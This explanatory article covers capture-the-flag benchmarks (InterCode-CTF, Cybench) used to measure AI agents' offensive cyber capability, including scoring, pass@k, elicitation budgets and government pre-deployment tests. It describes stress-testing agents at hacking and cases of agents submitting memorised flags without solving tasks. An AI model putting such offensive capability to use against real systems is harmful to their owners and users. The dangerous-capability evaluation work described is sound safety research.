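# Capture-the-flag benchmarks for AI cyber capability: what expert-level success rates show and how elicitation budgets change them

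## What a capture-the-flag test is and how an AI model is scored on it

A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a security exercise in which the solver must recover a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system or file. Security professionals and students use CTFs for competition and training. Since 2023, CTFs have also been one of the main ways to measure how well language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can carry out offensive cyber work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models began to complete expert-level tasks in 2025, up from apprentice-level tasks in 2023. The meaning of such a result depends on the tasks and on how many tries, how much text and which tools the evaluator allowed.

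### The competitions and their categories

Capture-the-flag (CTF) contests are named after the outdoor game in which players hunt for a physical flag. The security conference DEF CON has hosted a well-known CTF since 1996. In *CTF Events*, Janse van Rensburg and Baker (2021) analysed data on 879 public events for the EU's cybersecurity agency. Most events use the "Jeopardy" format, in which teams solve stand-alone challenges in any order for points. In the attack-defence format, teams compete to take and keep control of a set of machines. Jeopardy challenges suit AI testing better because each one can be run separately and has a definite answer.

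Five categories turn up at most events:

- **Web:** the solver exploits a flaw in a website or web application to reach the flag.
- **Cryptography:** the solver breaks a weak encryption scheme, or a faulty implementation of one.
- **Reverse engineering:** the solver works out how a compiled program operates and extracts the flag from it.
- **Binary exploitation ("pwn"):** the solver exploits a flaw in a program that runs on a remote server.
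- **Forensics:** the solver examines unfamiliar data, such as a damaged file or recorded network traffic, and finds the flag inside.

Organisers usually add some miscellaneous puzzles. According to Janse van Rensburg and Baker, harder events concentrate on the categories closest to real attacks, while beginners' events include more games. *Cybersecurity Knowledge and Skills Taught in Capture the Flag Challenges* (2021), an analysis of 15,963 written solutions, found plenty of technical material, such as cryptography and network security, but little on the human side, such as social engineering (tricking people into giving access).

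### One attempt, step by step

A language model by itself only produces text. To attempt a challenge, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, instructions, memory and a stopping rule. An agent is a model that works in a loop inside a scaffold, issuing commands and reading the results.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the loop for its benchmark of 40 professional-level competition tasks. Each task consists of a text description, some starter files and an evaluator program. Each attempt runs in an isolated environment, with the agent in one software container that has standard security tools and any target server in another on the same private network. The model first receives the task text, which states the goal and points to the target and the files. It replies with a command, which the scaffold executes. The scaffold then returns the output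 and adds it to the model's memory, and the model writes its next command. This continues until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit. Yan, in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, puts that limit at 15 rounds for Cybench's original unguided runs.

The evaluator program then compares the submitted string with the real flag and records a 1 if they match or a 0 if they don't. Cybench also counts a success if the flag appears in a command's output, and Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) accepts it in the command, the output or the model's own text. Every variant checks only whether the string is correct, not how the agent got it.

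The evaluator has to reset the environment between attempts, since a leftover file could help the next attempt. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) run the agent and the target on separate virtual machines and restore both after every run. They also keep the full trajectory, a record of the agent's actions and the outputs it received.

Evaluators measure the length of an attempt in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The context window limits how much text the model can take in at one time, while the token budget limits how much it may read and write over the whole attempt. The budget can be far larger than the window because the model rereads its history at each turn. An agent with a history of 50,000 tokens reads 5 million tokens over its next 100 turns, even if the history stops growing. In the AISI paper *How Inference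 Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) therefore count input, output and reasoning tokens together.

Long attempts also overflow the context window, so the scaffold must drop some of the earlier text. Cybench's original agent kept only the opening prompt and its last three exchanges. Newer scaffolds use compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the older turns. An agent that keeps only recent exchanges may forget what it learned twenty commands ago, so its score depends partly on the scaffold.

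### Why evaluators use the format, and what it leaves out

Scoring is automatic, so an evaluator can score thousands of attempts without reading them. Every challenge also has a known solution. Zhang and colleagues attach a solution script to each Cybench task and run it automatically to verify that the task works, because a broken server would otherwise look like a failure by the model. Competitions also record which human teams solved each challenge and how fast, so evaluators can compare the model's results with theirs.

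All-or-nothing scoring is coarse because, as Yan points out, an agent that finds the flaw but cannot exploit it gets the same zero as one that never finds it. Cybench and the benchmark by Al-Kaswan and colleagues both offer partial credit for intermediate steps.

A larger difficulty is that nobody defends the target. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model tested on 50 challenges from Irregular, a company that builds security evaluations, and notes that the suite omits live opponents, hardened real-world systems, and persistence (keeping access to a system after breaking in). Stealth doesn't matter in such a test either, because a noisy attempt carries no penalty. AISI expressed the same reservation in 2026 about its much larger simulated networks. Evaluators can test stealth separately, as the Google DeepMind framework does with challenges in which the agent must avoid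 detection software.

The task text also tells the agent things a real attacker would have to work out. It names the target, so the agent doesn't have to choose one, and it implies that a way in exists. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), an account of an AI agent in a contest on industrial systems, raises this second point about CTFs in general. An agent that knows a solution exists has good reason to keep trying, while a real attacker may spend the same effort on a system with no usable flaw.

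Researchers disagree about how much all this matters. Zhang and colleagues accept that some challenges are toy puzzles but argue that carefully chosen ones are effective proxies for real hacking, and some of their tasks involve publicly catalogued flaws in real software. The *Beam Model Technical Report* treats strong CTF performance as "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of real-world offensive uplift. But it may not even be necessary, because these challenges test little social engineering, and a model that scores poorly on them could still help an attacker write deceptive messages.

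### Ways to grade difficulty

"Expert-level" has no single definition, and suites grade their tasks on at least four different scales.

The simplest way to label a task's difficulty is by the intended audience of the competition it came from. Contests range from beginner events for high-school students to expert events with large cash prizes, and both AISI and OpenAI have sorted tasks into high-school, university and professional levels. These labels are imprecise because each contest mixes easy and hard challenges. For example, Cybench's "professional" tasks took the fastest human team from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

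AISI also grades tasks by how much experience a person would typically need to complete them. The highest of its four tiers calls for ten or more years. This scale is easy to explain to a policymaker, but it is a poor guide to how much work a task takes, because a specialist may need only half an hour to apply a skill that took ten years to learn.

First-solve time, the time the first human team took to solve a challenge in competition, is an actual measurement, but several things distort it. It records the fastest of many teams, and it may include time when nobody was working on the challenge, because teams can take challenges in any order. Team sizes also differ between events.

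The fourth scale is expert working time, which is how long a skilled person would need for the task. Researchers can use it to put challenges from different suites on one axis and to compare a task's length with the number of tokens an agent needs to solve it.

### Success rate and pass@k

The success rate is the share of attempts that recover the flag, averaged over tasks. In Google DeepMind's 2025 tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, or 22%. It solved 4 of the 8 easy ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones, so its success rate would have been much higher or lower on a suite with a different mix of difficulties.

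Many reports use a second measure, pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the standard way to estimate it. The evaluator makes n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, and counts the number c that succeed. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success. The evaluator averages the result over all tasks.

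If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts at a task, the formula for k = 1 gives 1 − 7/10, or 30%, which is the success rate. For k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. An evaluator could therefore correctly report either 30% or 92% success from the same runs, depending on k. With one success in 10 attempts, the two figures would be 10% and 50%.

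Chen and colleagues show that using the observed 30% to calculate the chance of at least one success in five attempts, as 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%, gives a biased estimate. Their own formula is right on average, but its estimate can still be far off when the sample is small. At the usual 95% confidence level, 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem, which few evaluators could do for a long cyber task.

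A reader also cannot convert between success rate and pass@5 for a whole suite. Suppose a model has a 30% success rate on ten tasks. If it always solves three of them and never solves the rest, pass@5 is also 30%. If it solves each task in 3 of 10 attempts, pass@5 is 92%. Extra attempts help only in the second case, and a reader needs the results for each task to know which case applies.

Chen and colleagues note that pass@k is equivalent to having an all-knowing judge pick the best of k attempts. This is generous for ordinary programming, where a user may not know which of five answers is right. It is less generous in a CTF, because a captured flag identifies the successful attempt. Pass@k also does not penalize failed attempts, although outside the test each one might have alerted a defender.

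*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the formula also requires independent attempts. Several submissions within one attempt are not independent, because the agent learns from each rejection. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiments, which covered subjects other than cyber, a model could submit up to 999 answers in a single attempt. A success under that rule still counts as one success in one attempt, but it is easier to get than when only one answer is allowed.

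### The elicitation budget

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get a model's best performance on a task. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: improving prompts, giving the model tools, choosing among several candidate answers, adding a scaffold, and having groups of model instances criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

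The elicitation budget is everything the evaluator spends on this effort. Its parts, with published examples:

| Part | What it limits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text read and written in one attempt | 50 million, on 71 challenges (McFadyen and colleagues) |
| Turns | Commands before the run stops | 15, in Cybench's first unguided runs (Yan) |
| Attempts | Fresh starts at each task | 5 (McFadyen and colleagues) |
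| Money | Price of the model and its runs | At most $5 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Al-Kaswan and colleagues) |
| Tools | What the agent can do | A command line and filtered web search (Al-Kaswan and colleagues) |

The elicitation budget should also include human work on the prompts and the scaffold, although there is no common unit for measuring it. According to Palisade Research's *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), later teams have often gotten much better performance from a model than its first evaluators did, through accumulated knowledge, extra effort or luck.

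This kind of work can also inflate a score if the evaluator keeps adjusting the scaffold to the same tasks that produce the final number. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends tuning on some tasks and scoring on others, typically holding back 20–30% for the final score. On a suite of 71 challenges, that leaves only 14 to 21 for the final score.

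Researchers have not settled how much elicitation is enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the effort a motivated bad actor would make as its standard, and notes that some further improvement is always possible. The answer also depends on which attacker is being considered. McFadyen and colleagues treat high-budget results as evidence about well-resourced groups and low-budget results as evidence about everyone else.

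If a model solves 20% of a suite and the score is published without its budget, readers can't tell whether the remaining tasks are beyond the model or the evaluator stopped the runs too soon. *CT0* (2026), a report on a cybersecurity model, says that a Cybench figure with no stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model".

A fixed token cap lowers results unevenly because it cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found, across 78 of AISI's CTF tasks, that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. The number varies widely, but a one-minute task takes roughly thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions. AISI deliberately keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens in one series of tests because, without it, the newest models succeed too often for the suite to measure how long a task they can handle.

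Models also differ in how much they gain from a larger budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used completed Cybench runs to work out which would still have succeeded under a lower limit. Success rates rose with larger dollar and token budgets, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, showed almost no gain because of how it was tested. Its original runs had a low cap, so they could not include successes that needed a larger budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* recommends that evaluators publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time with every result, and some organisations now do.

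## InterCode-CTF: student-level tasks and the effect of a better agent

InterCode-CTF, released in 2023, was the first interactive CTF benchmark for language-model agents. Its tasks are easy by current standards, and the best models had solved nearly all of them by 2025. The benchmark is still useful as history because three teams ran different agents on roughly the same tasks during 2024 and reported scores of 29%, 72% and 95%.

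### A hundred tasks from a school competition

The InterCode-CTF tasks come from picoCTF, a security competition for high-school students. In *Language Agents as Hackers*, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues describe how two of them solved 100 challenges on the picoCTF website, copied the files into a software container and solved each challenge again there to check that it worked. They took about three and a half minutes per task on average, and up to 15 minutes for the difficult ones.

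A third of the tasks test general skills, such as searching a file for text. Another 27 involve reverse engineering, 19 cryptography and 15 forensics. Only four involve binary exploitation and two involve the web, partly because the container had no browser. A high score on InterCode-CTF is therefore weak evidence that a model can attack websites or live servers.

The agent worked at a command line, where it could also run Python code, and had 10 turns to find and submit the flag. The design came from *InterCode*, a more general framework for testing coding agents. Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) had used it to measure how much a model gains from seeing the results of its commands. GPT-4 solved 9.1% of database query tasks with a single reply and 73.7% with up to 10 turns. Some of that gain came from extra guesses, since a run ended as soon as any answer was right.

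GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 CTF tasks. It solved 20 of the 33 general-skills tasks but only 20 of the other 67, including 4 of 19 in cryptography and none of the four in binary exploitation. It never solved a task after the fourth turn. When its first approach failed, it tended to repeat the same commands with small changes. Yang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had some security knowledge but could not turn it into a multi-step attack without further help. They also tried GPT-3.5 and two open models, which couldn't reliably write commands in a form the scaffold could read.

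### Three scores in one year

Google DeepMind used InterCode-CTF in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues, March 2024), where Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports this result as 29%. According to *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), Gemini Ultra, the largest version, only marginally outperformed an open model called Lemur-70B-Chat. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the model family, covers a range of CTF challenges. With access to a command line, the better versions solved various entry-level challenges, but all versions struggled with challenges that required longer exploration and planning.

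The DeepMind team noticed that the agent often had the correct action among its candidates but did not rank it first, which already hinted that 29% understated what the model could do.

In September 2024, Abramovich and colleagues reported that EnIGMA, an agent with tools for operating interactive programs, which keep running and wait for further input, solved 72 of 100 tasks. It made one attempt at each task and could spend up to $3 on it.

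Three months later, Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research reported that their agent solved 81 of 85 tasks, or 95%. It had no interactive tools. It used GPT-4o to reason and write commands, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, to make a plan partway through. It had up to 30 turns per attempt and up to five attempts per task.

These scores are out of different numbers of tasks because some tasks had stopped working. Several depended on web resources that no longer existed, and two required the agent to look at an image. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 tasks. They say that DeepMind dropped the same 15 and seven more, which would leave 78, but elsewhere they give 81. Inspect Evals' *InterCode CTF*, a public version of the DeepMind test, has 78. Other teams have used 76, 90 or 91 tasks.

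The choice of tasks affects the comparison. If EnIGMA solved none of the 15 tasks that Palisade dropped, it solved 72 of the remaining 85, or 85%, and Palisade's lead shrinks from 23 percentage points to about 10. Palisade's agent also had five attempts to EnIGMA's one. The comparison is good evidence that an agent doesn't need interactive tools to score highly on these tasks, but weak evidence that the plainer agent was better.

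Comparing the three studies also does not show how much each cause contributed to the rise from 29% to 95%. The model, scaffold, number of attempts and set of tasks all changed, and the Palisade paper's comparison table gives only totals.

### What the gains came from

Palisade's experiments on its own agents are more informative, because they used the same 85 tasks throughout. Four of the results form a sequence:

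| Scaffold | Model | Attempts per task | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | GPT-4o | 1 | 26 |
| Basic | GPT-4o | Up to 10 | 43 |
| Improved | GPT-4o | Up to 5 | 79 |
| Improved | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | Up to 5 | 81 |

With the basic scaffold, which closely followed the 2023 design, the agent solved 17 more tasks when given repeated attempts. With the improved scaffold, it solved another 36, using the same model and half as many attempts. The improved scaffold gave the agent a full record of its earlier commands, more turns, more preinstalled software and a stricter output format. It also prompted the model to reason before acting and to make a plan. Using a stronger model for the plan led to only two more solved tasks.

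Most of the improvement in this sequence therefore came from tools and prompting, though the exact split depends on the order of the steps. Extra attempts might have added less to the better agent because it had fewer failures left to fix.

Turtayev and colleagues also changed parts of the final agent one at a time. Restoring the original way of reading the model's commands reduced the number of solved tasks by eight, cutting the limit from 30 turns to 10 reduced it by four, and removing either the planning step or the additional software reduced it by three. No single part accounts for the gain of 36. The smaller differences may be partly chance, since the team had seen agents solve a task once and fail it the next time under identical settings. All these variants kept five attempts, so the experiment did not measure how much the repeated attempts contributed. A more elaborate agent that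 explored several lines of attack in parallel did no better than the simpler one.

Tuning may also have inflated the 95% figure. The team adjusted the scaffold and installed extra software after studying logs from the same tasks, and held out no tasks for the final score.

The effect of a newer model is less clear. In the basic scaffold with one attempt, GPT-4 solved 40 tasks, the newer GPT-4o solved 26 and o1-preview solved 49. In the improved scaffold, replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini for everything but planning reduced the total from 81 to 71, still 22 more than o1-preview solved in the basic scaffold.

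*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison of models, because the team gave several open models the same scaffold, an updated version of EnIGMA, with one attempt and up to 40 turns on 91 tasks. Before any cyber-specific training by the team, scores ranged from 0% for a 7-billion-parameter model built for software engineering to 68% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which shows that a good scaffold cannot make up for ability the model lacks. Two other models with 32 billion parameters scored 34% and 66%, so size alone did not determine the result.

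Even so, the Palisade results changed how one could read the earlier scores. In the basic scaffold, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 40 of the 85 tasks with one attempt and 53 with ten. Treating the one-attempt score as the limit of the model's ability would have underestimated it, and the error would have been larger for GPT-4o. Turtayev and colleagues argued that previous studies had not drawn out the models' full capabilities, and called for stronger evaluations of dangerous capabilities. A low score is weak evidence of safety unless the evaluator can show that they made a serious effort to raise it.

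### How much a small budget buys

That raises the question of how much effort is realistic for an attacker. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) fixed the budget in advance at 8 hours of computing on one H100, a type of AI chip common in data centres, at a cost of under $36. They used the open model Qwen2.5-Coder, which has 32 billion parameters, and gave it no help from people or stronger models.

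After removing 10 broken tasks, the team put 54 of the remaining 90 into a development set and kept 36 for the final test. Keeping the test tasks separate protected the result from the tuning that may have inflated Palisade's. The starting agent solved 58% of the test tasks with one attempt of up to 20 turns at each. The team then compared five general ways of using the budget, including more attempts, longer runs and changes to the agent or the model.

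The best use of the budget raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline, from 58% to at least 81%, or about eight more tasks out of 36.

The two figures measure slightly different things, though. The 58% is for one attempt, while the largest gains count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. The budget allowed up to 33 attempts of the original length per task, so a good part of the improvement comes from being able to retry. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this by separating two situations. An attacker with a copy of a program can retry freely, while one attacking a live login page may be locked out after a few failures and must do any preparation beforehand. The gains were smaller in the second situation.

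With a single attempt, performance stopped improving at 40 turns. The agent often got stuck repeating one command, as GPT-4 had in 2023. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep increasing the number of attempts and turns until the score levels off, and publish evidence that it has. This standard is practical for easy tasks like these but expensive for harder suites, where later experiments with much larger token budgets still produced new successes.

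### The training-data objection

The tasks and their solutions were public, so a model may have seen them in training. Competitors routinely publish write-ups of their solutions. Zhuo and colleagues collected 6,188 usable write-ups from 543 competitions, after leaving out the competitions that supply the main benchmarks.

Turtayev and colleagues began to suspect that models had seen the benchmark in training when an agent based on GPT-3.5 got stuck and submitted flags from other tasks. To test this, they asked an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right. Seven of those took only one or two turns, which the researchers attributed to the tasks being straightforward. They could not confirm their suspicion, but thought the training data of OpenAI's models probably included part of the benchmark. This might also explain why GPT models started out ahead of Gemini.

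Removing those nine tasks would barely change Palisade's result. If the final agent had solved all nine, it would still have solved 72 of the other 76, or 95%. But the test could only detect flags that a model could produce outright. A model that remembered the method from a write-up would still need to run the commands, and its attempt would look like an ordinary solution.

Contamination is a poor explanation for the difference between scaffolds, because GPT-4o had the same training data when it solved 43 tasks as when it solved 79. A better scaffold might have helped it use solutions it partly remembered, so contamination mainly affects how well the 79 successes predict performance on new challenges.

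Evidence from other benchmarks suggests the concern is reasonable. *CTFusion* (2026) tested the same agents on live contests and on NYU CTF Bench, a public set of 200 older challenges from a university competition. The combination of model and agent that did best on the older set solved 19% of it but only 10% of the live challenges, although the live challenges may also have been harder. In an audit titled *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), Milner, Shao and colleagues found a case on InterCode-CTF in which the agent could not download the program it was supposed to examine, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag anyway.

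### After saturation

Frontier models had nearly saturated the benchmark by mid-2025. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 74 of 76 InterCode tasks with a simple scaffold, counting a task as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeded. Gemini 2.0 had already done about as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 1 of 13 challenges from Hack The Box, which are much harder.

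Other systems showed a similar drop. The Qwen2.5 model that solved 68% of InterCode tasks in Zhuo and colleagues' tests solved about 5% of NYU CTF Bench with the same scaffold. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) gives EnIGMA's best-known result on that benchmark as 13.5%. Palisade's claim that models had surpassed the high-school level was therefore compatible with very poor results at the next level of difficulty.

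*Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) also uses InterCode-CTF, to test language models small enough to run on local hardware. Its school-level tasks are still a challenge for these models.

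## Cybench: professional competition tasks, 2024 to 2026

Zhang and colleagues released Cybench in August 2024, when the main public CTF sets for AI agents came from student competitions. Its 40 tasks come from professional-level contests, and the best model in the first tests solved seven of them. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had solved every Cybench task it attempted, on every attempt. Four months later, six other strong models, run with a different agent and a spending cap of $3 per attempt, had a median score of 36%.

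### Tasks, first-solve times and subtasks

The tasks come from four competitions: Hack The Box's Cyber Apocalypse, SekaiCTF, Glacier and HKCert. Zhang and colleagues chose contests from 2022 to 2024 to reduce the chance that models had seen the tasks in training. Nearly half the tasks came out after December 2023, the training cutoff of every model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fifteen tasks are cryptography problems and eight are web challenges, but only two involve binary exploitation, so the total score depends heavily on cryptography.

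Cybench ranks its tasks by first-solve time, the time the first human team took to solve each one. Eleven tasks took 11 minutes or less, half took less than 52 minutes, and the second-hardest took about seven and a half hours. The hardest is an outlier at 24 hours and 54 minutes. The Cybench leaderboard lists each model's success rate and the longest first-solve time among the tasks it solved. The times are not fully comparable across the four contests, because the figure for one of them covers only the top eight teams.

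Because most tasks were too hard for the models of 2024, Zhang and colleagues also split each one into subtasks, which are questions that take the agent through the solution step by step. The answer to the last question is the flag. In one web task, for example, the first question is which file contains the account credentials. The agent gets a few commands to find each answer and one attempt to submit it, then moves on whether or not it was right.

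Cybench reports three scores. Unguided performance is the success rate without subtasks. Subtask performance is the share of subtask questions answered correctly, and subtask-guided performance counts only whether the agent found the flag after working through the subtasks. In the web task, GPT-4o missed one of five questions but still found the flag, so it scored 80% for subtask performance and 100% for subtask-guided performance.

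### The first results

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models, allowing one attempt per task and at most 15 rounds. They limited input to 6,000 tokens, which is very little text for a professional-level task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best unguided score, 17.5%. GPT-4o solved 12.5%, Claude 3 Opus and o1-preview 10% each, and the other four models between 5% and 7.5%.

The hardest task that any model solved without guidance had a first-solve time of 11 minutes. Between them, the models solved eight of the 11 tasks with first-solve times of 11 minutes or less, and none of the other 29.

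The subtask scores reflected some ability that the unguided scores did not. o1-preview answered 46.8% of the subtask questions correctly, the most of any model, although it found only four flags unguided. With the subtasks as a guide, GPT-4o solved seven tasks instead of five, including one with a first-solve time of 52 minutes, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved six instead of seven. Each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 percentage points, and many of these differences are only one or two tasks.

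The team also tried four scaffolds on the two leading models, this time counting the best of three attempts. A more capable terminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 17.5% to 20% but lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 10%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the terminal's extra options also complicated the agent's job. An evaluator who chose a scaffold by testing only one of these models could therefore have underestimated the other.

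### The government tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, now CAISI) and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its October release and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 before its December release. Only the US institute used Cybench.

In the Claude test, the agent made ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). An attempt failed if the agent had not submitted the flag after 100 messages, each with one command or other tool call. The agent had a command line, Python, file-editing tools and software for analysing compiled programs, and it could see a record of all its earlier steps. US AISI also fixed bugs in some tasks. The o1 test used the same limits, with some changes to the scaffold because the early version of o1 being tested had trouble calling tools (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

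| Model | Zhang and colleagues, one attempt | US AISI, November 2024, pass@1 | US AISI, December 2024, pass@1 | US AISI, December 2024, pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 19.0% | 21.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June version | 17.5% | 25.3% | 26.2% | 32.5% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 25.8% | 25.8% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version | – | 26.5% | 29.8% | 35.0% |
| o1 | – | – | 34.5% | 45.0% |

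US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported a headline pass@10 of 32.5% for the new model, against 35% for the best older model, so the new model appeared to be no better.

The older models did much better in US AISI's tests than in the original tests by Zhang and colleagues. o1-preview's single-attempt success rate was 25.8%, up from 10%. Longer attempts explain part of the improvement, since every model's score fell significantly when US AISI counted only successes within 15 messages. The fuller record of earlier steps and the repaired tasks may also have helped, but US AISI did not test these separately.

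Cutting the limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered the new Claude's success rate by less than one percentage point, and US AISI suggested that going beyond 100 might have only a modest effect. A month later, however, o1 kept solving more tasks as the number of messages grew, past the point where the other models had levelled off, so a limit that is high enough for one model can be too low for a later one.

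o1 solved at least 12 tasks in all ten attempts and failed 22 in all ten, so retries could change the outcome on only the few remaining tasks.

#### How certain were the scores?

Both reports give a standard error with each score, such as 34.5% ± 7.1 for o1's pass@1. It is calculated from the variation in results between tasks and mainly reflects how much the score might change with a different set of 40 tasks. The December report warns that it does not cover changes to the agent. The table suggests that such changes, or chance, also affect scores. The October Claude's score rose by about three percentage points between the two reports, more than the gap between it and the June version in November.

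The standard errors can also understate how clearly two models differ when both attempted the same tasks. o1's pass@10 was 45% ± 8 and the October Claude's was 35% ± 7.6, a gap that could easily be chance judging by those figures alone. But o1 solved all 14 tasks that Claude solved, plus four more. Comparing the models task by task gives o1 a lead of 10 points with a standard error of about 5, which is fairly good evidence that it was stronger on tasks like these, with this agent.

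The UK institute used 47 challenges of its own, 15 public and 32 private, and also allowed ten attempts. On the easiest tasks, which should need technical skills but no security expertise, o1 solved fewer than the October Claude, 79% compared with 90%. At the next level, "apprentice", the o1 report gives two different figures for o1, 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results.

The British testers also gave Claude hints on tasks it had failed. On one task, Claude consistently found two of the three flaws but did not get through the central step even with hints, so an ordinary CTF score would have recorded only a failure.

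#### How well first-solve time predicts success

The US results support using first-solve time as a rough guide to difficulty. In the December tests, all five models solved nine of the 11 quickest tasks at least once, and no model solved any task that took the first human team more than 75 minutes.

First-solve time is a less reliable guide to the difficulty of individual tasks. o1 solved a cryptography task with a first-solve time of 42 minutes in all ten attempts. No model solved another cryptography task, which had taken people nine minutes, in more than three of ten attempts, and none solved a third that had taken 29 minutes. First-solve times are imprecise, and tasks that are easy for people may be hard for models. Solving a 75-minute task therefore doesn't show that a model can do whatever a skilled team can do in 75 minutes.

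### The rise to a perfect score

Scores rose slowly at first in 2025. TakeoverBench, a website that relates benchmark results to AI takeover scenarios, lists Claude Opus 4 (May) and Opus 4.1 (August) at 38% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) at 55%. Scores then rose quickly, according to the system cards Anthropic publishes with its models.

In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported a pass@1 of 82% for that model, compared with 60% for Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026, it reported 90% for Sonnet 4.6 and 93% for Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 also solved every task at least once in 30 attempts, and Anthropic declared the benchmark saturated.

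The April 2026 card for Mythos Preview lists higher scores for the same older models. Anthropic explains that its grading had wrongly counted successful submissions as failures.

| Model | Pass@1 in earlier cards | Pass@1 in the April 2026 card | Attempts per task, April 2026 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 89% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 96% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 100% | 30 |
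| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 100% | 10 |

A seven-point correction is large for a test valued mainly for its automatic scoring. It also means that Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of the scale in February, although its published score suggested that a model could still score higher.

None of these figures covers the whole benchmark. Anthropic left out one task for Opus 4.5, three for Sonnet 4.6 and five in the April comparison, citing infrastructure problems and, in the earlier cards, lack of time. Leaving out tasks could have raised some scores if those tasks were hard. If Mythos Preview had failed all five missing tasks, its score on the full benchmark would have been 87.5%.

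The small number of attempts per task also limits the claim. Ten successes in ten attempts are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as about 69%. But Mythos Preview made 350 attempts across all 35 tasks without a failure, so its average success rate on them must be close to 99% or higher.

Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 a code editor, several terminal sessions at once and standard security tools, but none of the three cards states a token, turn or spending limit with its Cybench score. The results therefore show what the models could do in Anthropic's own set-up, but readers can't work out how many tokens or turns, or how much money, the successes took.

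### Why another study found 36%

In their August 2026 audit, Milner and colleagues tested three American models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) and three Chinese models (Qwen 3.7 Max, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They used the default settings of D-CIPHER, a scaffold in which one agent plans the attack and delegates steps to others. An attempt counted as a failure if its model costs exceeded $3. The median model recovered 36% of the Cybench flags.

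At least four differences could explain the distance between this figure and Anthropic's 100%.

Five of the six models come from other companies, and some may be weaker at these tasks. The 36% is also a median, so the best of the six could have scored well above it. Weaker models are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because all six were among the strongest available at the time.

If a model costs $5 per million input tokens and its agent has built up a history of 50,000 tokens, each turn costs at least 25 cents, so a $3 spending cap covers at most 12 such turns. Many providers charge less for repeated text, which would stretch the budget, but a $3 cap still ends long attempts early. It should lower scores most on Cybench, where many tasks took human teams hours.

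Anthropic tests its models in an environment it built for them, while Milner and colleagues ran six models in one agent scaffold without adjusting it to any of them. Their results on InterCode-CTF suggest that this difference affects scores. Their median was 79%, whereas Palisade's agent had reached 95% with much older models, though Palisade allowed several attempts per task and removed the broken tasks.

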